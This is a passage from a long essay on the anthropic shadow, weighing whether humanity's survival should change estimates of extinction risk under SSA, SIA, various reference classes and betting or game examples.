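Thomas answers by imagining a second planet, Mars, which has its own sequence of generations and no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, is Jack's contemporary and learns all about the Earth's history. She could have discovered that a volcano had ended life on Earth, so she is in the position of a spectator at the firing squad. If Jill may take the record at face value and Jack may not, their evidence must differ in some way.

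Thomas tries to remove every difference he can between what Jack and Jill know. Both know the value of Q and how many eruptions there have been. Both also know that there is an nth Earthling called Jack and an nth Martian called Jill, and that they are one of the two. The only remaining difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". This could affect Jack's view of volcanoes only if he were more likely to turn out to be Jack under some values of P than under others. But whatever P is, there are exactly two people he might be, and Thomas thinks he should treat them as equally likely.

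Thomas says Jack can't claim that he, unlike Jill, knew in advance that there had been no fatal eruption. Jack has to discover that he lives on the Earth, as he does everything else about his situation, and for all he could have known beforehand, he might have been Jill.

The argument holds up well if Jack and Jill bet. Take a million solar systems where P is 1/11 and a million where it is 1/2, and suppose the two meet whenever Jack exists and the record shows one eruption in eleven periods. According to the table, they meet in 39,091 systems, and P is 1/11 in 98.6 per cent of these. If Jack applies the correction and bets on 1/2 at even odds, he will lose to Jill nearly every time. This result doesn't depend on counting planets where Jack was never born, because the total includes only systems where he exists.

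The part of the argument about Jill is weaker. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and on some theories this affects how likely Jill should consider such eruptions before she looks at the record. Thomas avoids the problem by holding that in ordinary situations we should match our confidence to the known chances. Without a rule like this, the comparison shows that Jack and Jill should agree, but not what they should agree on. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point in the discussion of Thomas's paper. He thought that Jack and Jill have equivalent evidence even on a theory that tells you to reason as a random member of some group of observers, provided that they use the same group and it doesn't treat them differently. But the choice of theory could still change Jill's answer, and therefore Jack's.

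Another problem is that Mars has no counterpart to Jill. If a theory makes the number of observers relevant, Jack's estimate of the danger from volcanoes on Earth may depend on whether anyone lives on Mars, which would be strange.

### Two published estimates

Thomas applies the same reasoning to two papers that tried to allow for the anthropic shadow. Both papers concern events that would have ended the human line or destroyed the Earth, so there is no count of survived disasters to correct, and the dispute is over the no-update claim.

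In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they regarded higher rates as almost certainly ruled out.

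They then worried that a species might need a long time to become capable of studying its own past, so that any species doing so would find a long record behind it. To test this, they recalculated the likelihoods given that humans became observers before dying out. The effect depended on how observers arise. If it takes one lucky step that could happen at any time, the bound rises to at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, however rare the step is, because a lineage facing a very high risk would have to produce observers quickly or not at all. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few lineages that produced observers would usually have only about 1,000 years of history behind them. But if becoming an observer takes a fixed period of almost 200,000 years, our long record does little to rule out high extinction rates.

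Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected the fixed period as implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The timing therefore seems to have involved a good deal of chance.

According to Thomas, they had no need to reject it. We know that humans have survived for 200,000 years and that they became observers within that time. The probability of both is

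Pr(observers within 200,000 years | survival) × e^(−200,000μ)

The first factor is the same for every value of μ, because natural risks don't affect how quickly a surviving species learns to do science. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and the original bound of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ stands even if the period is fixed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had treated humanity's survival to the point of observing anything as background, when it was part of the evidence. Weisberg made the same objection to Sober's treatment of the prisoner. Counting survival as evidence strengthens Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main conclusion that selection effects are unlikely to distort the bound much.

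Thomas's paper is still a working paper, and none of the authors he criticises seems to have published a reply. Thomas thanks two people for comments, including Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, though this doesn't show that Ord agrees with him.

The other estimate is Tegmark and Bostrom's bound on vacuum decay. They set aside our survival and relied on the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before a decay destroys a given region. They calculated how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as ours for different values of τ, and ruled out values below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence.

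Thomas restores survival to the calculation. The universe was about 13.7 billion years old by the estimate then current, and the chance of avoiding decay for that long is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. If formation dates and the time observers take to evolve don't depend on τ, they contribute the same factor for every τ, so the bound depends only on this expression. It falls below 5 per cent when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years, which is therefore the new 95 per cent lower bound. This limit, from the simple survival argument that Tegmark and Bostrom had called flawed, is tighter than the one from the method they devised to replace it.

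The practical difference is small. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the same calculation raises the bound from 1.1 billion to about 2 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom combined a bound of one billion years with the estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, and concluded that accelerators carry a risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year. Thomas's method would roughly halve that maximum risk.

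## Assumptions that bring back some of the shadow

The comparison between Jack and Jill left open whether the number of people who ever live should affect what survivors believe. If it should, survival might cancel only part of the upward correction.

The two main theories of anthropic reasoning are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). According to SSA, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. According to SIA, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers.

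SSA and SIA give different answers in the doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, with equal probability, and you learn that you are the 500 millionth. Under SSA, you had a one in a billion chance of being that person if the total is a billion, and a one in a trillion chance if it is a trillion. You should therefore favour the smaller total by a thousand to one, which means humanity will probably die out early. Under SIA, the larger total starts with a thousand-to-one advantage because it contains more people. This cancels the shift towards the smaller total and leaves even odds.

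Both theories have awkward consequences. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the standard complaint about SIA, that it leads to a "Presumptuous Philosopher" who strongly prefers theories with a huge population just because they give him more chances to exist. If you are the only person so far, and a fair coin toss will decide whether a million more people come into existence, SSA makes you almost certain that they won't.

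### A single inhabited world

Jessica Taylor expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow if there is only one inhabited world, but when she worked through an example, she found that both theories reject it. In her model, a cold war has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely at the outset. A billion people live before the war, and if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find that you are one of the people living after the war.

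Under SSA, the likelihoods are

Pr(you live after the war | 99% risk) = 0.01 × ½ = 0.005

Pr(you live after the war | 10% risk) = 0.9 × ½ = 0.45

This favours the lower risk by 90 to 1, so the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Under SIA, the ratio depends on the expected number of people after the war, which is 10 million at the higher risk and 900 million at the lower, so it is also 90 to 1. The theories agree because every world that survives has the same population. If five billion people lived after the war instead of one billion, the ½ would become 5/6 in both lines and the ratio wouldn't change.

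The economist Philip Trammell made a similar check in the discussion of Thomas's paper. In his example, the chance of a fatal eruption at the end of year 1 is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. One person lives in each year, and the world lasts two years at most. For the person in year 2, the odds of the higher risk against the lower are 1/2 × 1/2 to 9/10 × 1/2 under SSA, and 1/2 to 9/10 under SIA. Both equal 5 to 9, so the probability of the higher risk falls from 1/2 to 5/14.

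SSA makes survival look more reassuring than SIA does. Under SSA, a person in year 1 should give the higher risk a probability of 15/26, or about 0.58, because of the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the probability is 1/2. In year 2 it is 5/14 under both, so it falls further under SSA.

Trammell says you would need a stranger rule to keep the probability at 1/2 after survival. You would pick a year at random, then a world with someone alive in that year, without letting the shortage of survivors in dangerous worlds affect the odds between high and low risk. Trammell doesn't think anyone endorses this rule.

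### Many worlds with the same risk

The best defence of the shadow starts by assuming that there are many inhabited planets. Suppose there are a hundred, and every one has a cold war. We don't know whether the risk is 99 per cent or 10 per cent, but it is the same for all of them. In the dangerous universe one planet survives, and in the safer universe 90 do. Each planet has one unit of population before the war and, if it survives, another unit afterwards.

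In this case the answer depends on the theory and on the reference class:

| Rule | Dangerous universe | Safer universe | Odds for the safer universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, all observers | 1/101 of them live after the war | 90/190 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, post-war observers only | 1/1 | 90/90 | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 1 unit of post-war people | 90 units | 90 to 1 |

The middle row shows a full anthropic shadow. Somebody survives in either universe. If you assume you could only have been one of the survivors, you were bound to find yourself after a war that didn't kill everyone, so your survival is no evidence about the risk.

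Survival counts in full as evidence even in the top row, where odds of 48 rather than 90 look like a partial shadow. Someone who lives before the war and applies SSA to all observers should favour the dangerous universe by 1.88 to 1, because a larger share of its people live before the war (100/101 against 100/190). After the war the odds are 48 to 1 against it, a change by a factor of 90. The shortfall from 90 to 48 comes from the doomsday argument, and Trammell and Crisford both think it is misleading to call that an anthropic shadow.

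The shadow under SSA is also usually small. Lukas Finnveden put two planets into Trammell's example and found that SSA gives the higher risk a probability of about 0.385 in year 2, compared with 0.357 under SIA. With a very large number of planets, the SSA figure rises only to 0.413, well below the 1/2 that a full shadow requires. The gap between SSA and SIA shrinks if the reference class contains many people whose numbers don't depend on the wars. Adding 10,000 units of them to the hundred-planet example changes the SSA odds from 48 to 1 to 89 to 1.

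The defence requires all the planets to share the same risk. If half the planets in one universe were dangerous and half were safer, an average of 0.5 dangerous planets and 45 safer ones would survive. The odds would then be 90 to 1 that a random survivor was on a safer planet, even if the reference class included only survivors. So the defence doesn't suit supervolcanoes very well, because they presumably erupt more often on some planets than on others. It suits vacuum decay better, since the laws of physics are probably the same everywhere. But the "planets" would then have to be regions too far apart for one bubble to reach them all.

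### Who belongs in the reference class

The full shadow needs a reference class made up only of people at the same stage of history as us. Crisford objects that this is arbitrary, and that it isn't clear what "the same stage" means on another planet. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after someone first used language. Crisford also points out that Bostrom, in his book *Anthropic Bias*, resisted the doomsday argument because he considered anthropic conclusions respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of class. The shadow, which Bostrom helped to introduce, seems to depend heavily on that choice too.

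The writer Scott Alexander was less troubled by this. He thought many planets probably do exist, and that accepting strange things about reference classes "seems like the price of admissions to anthropics". In his view, the critics have shown that the shadow isn't obviously true, but it may still be true and about as weird as every other anthropic paradox. Trammell expected even this weaker claim to be false, because the principle it requires would have stranger implications than SSA or SIA. He later conceded to Finnveden that his odd sampling rule could perhaps be described as SSA with a reference class tied to a particular time, though he knew of nobody who had argued for such a class.

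A narrow reference class may not bring back the full shadow when there is only one planet. SSA excludes worlds with nobody in the reference class, and a higher risk makes such a world more likely. In Taylor's single-world model, survival therefore still favours the lower risk by 90 to 1 when the class is post-war people. The narrow class produces a full shadow only when there are so many planets that some will survive whatever the risk.

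Alexander is right that every theory in this area has odd results, but this one makes people disagree with their own earlier judgments. Suppose a woman lives through the war on one of the hundred planets. Before the war, she can see that she is 90 times more likely to survive if the universe is the safer one, so she should plan to bet accordingly if she lives. Afterwards, if she reasons with the narrow class, she considers the odds even and abandons the plan, although she has learned nothing that she hadn't already planned for.

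Brewer and colleagues offer a more general reason to distrust narrow classes. They multiply the probability that a particular person exists by the probability of selecting that person from the class, and argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. In one of their examples, Alice knows she was born in Wales and wants to learn how its population compares with that of the United States. A class containing only Welsh people would be useless, because she would be Welsh whatever the answer. A class of post-war observers is similarly useless for learning how dangerous the war was. But Brewer and colleagues give only intuitive arguments for their general claim and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

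### Many firing squads

The same dispute arises with Leslie's prisoner if there are many executions. Suppose a million prisoners each face their own squad, and all the squads have the same secret order, either to kill or to miss. If the order is to kill, each prisoner has a one in a million chance of surviving, and if it is to miss, they all survive. One prisoner finds himself alive and hears nothing about the others.

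He could describe his evidence in two ways:

| Evidence | Order to kill | Order to miss | Odds for the order to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone survived" | 0.63 | 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| "I survived" | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

"Someone survived" and "I survived" are both true, but the first leaves out most of what he knows. With ten million squads, someone would almost certainly survive under either order, so he would learn practically nothing from "someone survived". Learning that he himself survived would still favour the order to miss by a factor of a million.

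The philosopher Roger White made this point against the argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse. Many universes make it more likely that some universe suits life, but not that this one does. White thought that people who infer a multiverse replace specific evidence with weaker evidence and so commit the inverse gambler's fallacy, like someone who walks into a casino, sees a double six and concludes that the dice must have been rolling all night. *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), on the site Conscience and Consciousness, gives an example involving birth. Jane learns that a fertility doctor agreed to fertilise the egg she came from only if he rolled five sixes. She would be wrong to infer that many other doctors were rolling dice, because their rolls don't make it any more likely that her doctor succeeded. Goff makes the same charge in a journal article, *Is the fine-tuning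 evidence for a multiverse?* (2024).

If White is right, the many-planets defence fails. Other planets make it likely that someone survives, but they don't affect the chance that this planet does, and that chance is 90 times higher in the safer universe.

Leslie would have disagreed with part of White's argument, because he thought many universes could explain fine-tuning. He also made an exception for a prisoner who is one of the rare survivors of immensely many squads. This exception works if the prisoner already knows that every squad meant to kill. Luck is then the only explanation left, and with enough squads it is no surprise that somebody was lucky. Without that knowledge, a large number of squads isn't enough. In the earlier calculation with a billion prisoners, nearly all the survivors had faced squads that meant to miss.

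Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, denies that the multiverse argument commits White's fallacy. In Bradley's view, the argument depends on the procedure that selects a universe for observation. Similarly, if someone had discarded all the dead planets before showing you one, as in Moss's case of the green skies, "someone survived" would be the right description of your evidence. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, adds that this kind of reasoning applies to any set of things with an uncertain selection, not just observers.

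This is the most promising defence of the shadow. Someone born after a catastrophe, unlike the prisoner, could not have picked out a planet beforehand and waited to see whether it survived. But Crisford's reply to Moss still applies, since nobody searched for a living planet on our behalf. Under SSA with a reference class of survivors, we must reason as if someone had, and the defence gives no independent reason to do so.

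### Trusting the known chances

Thomas tries to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA by relying on his rule that in ordinary situations we should match our confidence to the known chances.

The difficulty arises if a chance event affects how many people exist. Suppose a fair coin produces a world of ten people on heads and a hundred on tails, and Jacob, Gemma's owner, exists either way. He knows all this but not which person he is. On heads he has a one in ten chance of being Jacob, and on tails a one in a hundred chance, so learning that he is Jacob favours heads by ten to one. His confidence in heads can equal the coin's one-half chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

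Thomas thinks the rule should hold afterwards, when Jacob is in an ordinary situation. For someone with no idea who, where or when he is, Thomas says to "let the chips fall where they may". He thinks it would be unfortunate if we couldn't reason about a coin without first working out its effects on the world's population.

The rule makes the other 99 of the hundred planets irrelevant. The inhabitants know which planet is theirs, and its chance of surviving was either 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so they should favour the safer universe by 90 to 1.

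If Jacob should give the two worlds even odds once he knows who he is, as Thomas holds, then before he knew he must have favoured the larger world by ten to one, which is what SIA implies. One can avoid this conclusion by saying that Jacob also learns something from the fact that he exists or is a person, but Thomas doesn't take a position on this. A committed supporter of SSA can fairly reply that Thomas has assumed the answer to the disputed question, and Thomas expects this step to be controversial. But in the case of the million extra people, that supporter also has to reject the even odds of a fair coin, and most of us would sooner keep them.

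### Games that end when you lose

Another defence of the shadow focuses on decisions and doesn't need reference classes. It is a reply to *Anthropically blind*, an online critique of the shadow, which argues that survivors should do normal Bayesian updates. The reply describes a game in which a player fires a revolver at an antique vase. Between one and five of the six chambers are loaded, and she spins the drum before every shot. She wins a reward R each time the chamber is empty. If the gun fires, the vase breaks and the game ends, but she can stop at any time before that and keep the vase.

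With n loaded chambers, a player who never stops can expect to win

R × (6 − n) / n

According to the reply, she can't learn anything about n that would change her best strategy. While she is still playing, she has seen only empty chambers. If these change her beliefs at all, they make the gun seem safer, so they never give her a reason to stop. If the game looks too dangerous at the start, she won't play and will see no chambers.

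That may be true of this game, but as a commenter replied, a player's beliefs can change even if her strategy doesn't. After firing a hundred times without breaking the vase, she should be much more confident about the next shot, even though she was going to take it anyway.

The beliefs also matter if the game changes slightly. Suppose the vase is worth 3R and each value of n is equally likely. Playing is worth 1.74R on average, so she should take the vase. But suppose someone forces her to fire five times first, and all five chambers are empty. The probability that only one chamber is loaded rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent, and playing on is now worth about 4.05R, so she should keep firing. Humanity's position is more like this second case, since our ancestors did not choose to live on a planet with supervolcanoes.

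The reply also describes a game with near misses, which seems to produce a real shadow. Three of the six chambers are always loaded, but an unknown fraction b of the bullets are blanks, which leave the vase intact. The reply treats surviving many shots without hearing a blank as bad news, because most of the bullets must be real and the player must have been lucky. After ten empty chambers, its formula gives an average estimate for b of about 12 per cent, down from 50.

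The formula gives this result because it conditions on survival. The chance of ten empty chambers in a row is (1/2)¹⁰ whatever b is, so the empty chambers are no evidence about the blanks and the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Surviving ten shots is evidence for blanks, but hearing no blank among them is equally strong evidence against blanks. This is the cancellation argument, with near misses in place of eruptions.

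### An overinflated balloon

No direct defence of the shadow seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but some writers have continued to build on it. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin 2022) argues that the shadow implies "anthropic fragility". If we have survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Turchin's main worry is runaway global warming.

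Turchin's toy example is a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has a 50 per cent chance every 100 million years of exploding and sterilising the planet. The Earth would then have had about a one in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. He doesn't think the natural risk alone should alarm us, because we could still expect tens of millions of years left. He worries instead that we might disturb something already close to its limit.

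An anthropic shadow alone does not imply fragility. A tank that has survived a dozen battles because every shell missed is no weaker than a new one. Turchin accepts that fragility requires something to build up over time, like pressure in a balloon.

Turchin also considers the objection from SIA. If the half-life is 100 million years in one universe and 200 million in another, the second will have about six million times as many surviving planets, so we are probably there. He replies that all habitable planets still face some baseline danger. But that follows only if we have already ruled out a universe without the danger. Suppose someone starts with odds of a billion to one that the reactor exists, with the shorter half-life, over there being no reactor. After 4.5 billion years of survival, the odds should be about 35,000 to one against it.

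Other evidence could still show that we have been lucky. Turchin cites Tyrrell's 2020 simulations, in which chance played a significant part in whether Earth-like planets stayed habitable. If physical models show that the climate is easily upset, that is a good reason to be careful with it. But that reason comes from the models, and our long survival counts against the idea that the climate is easily upset.
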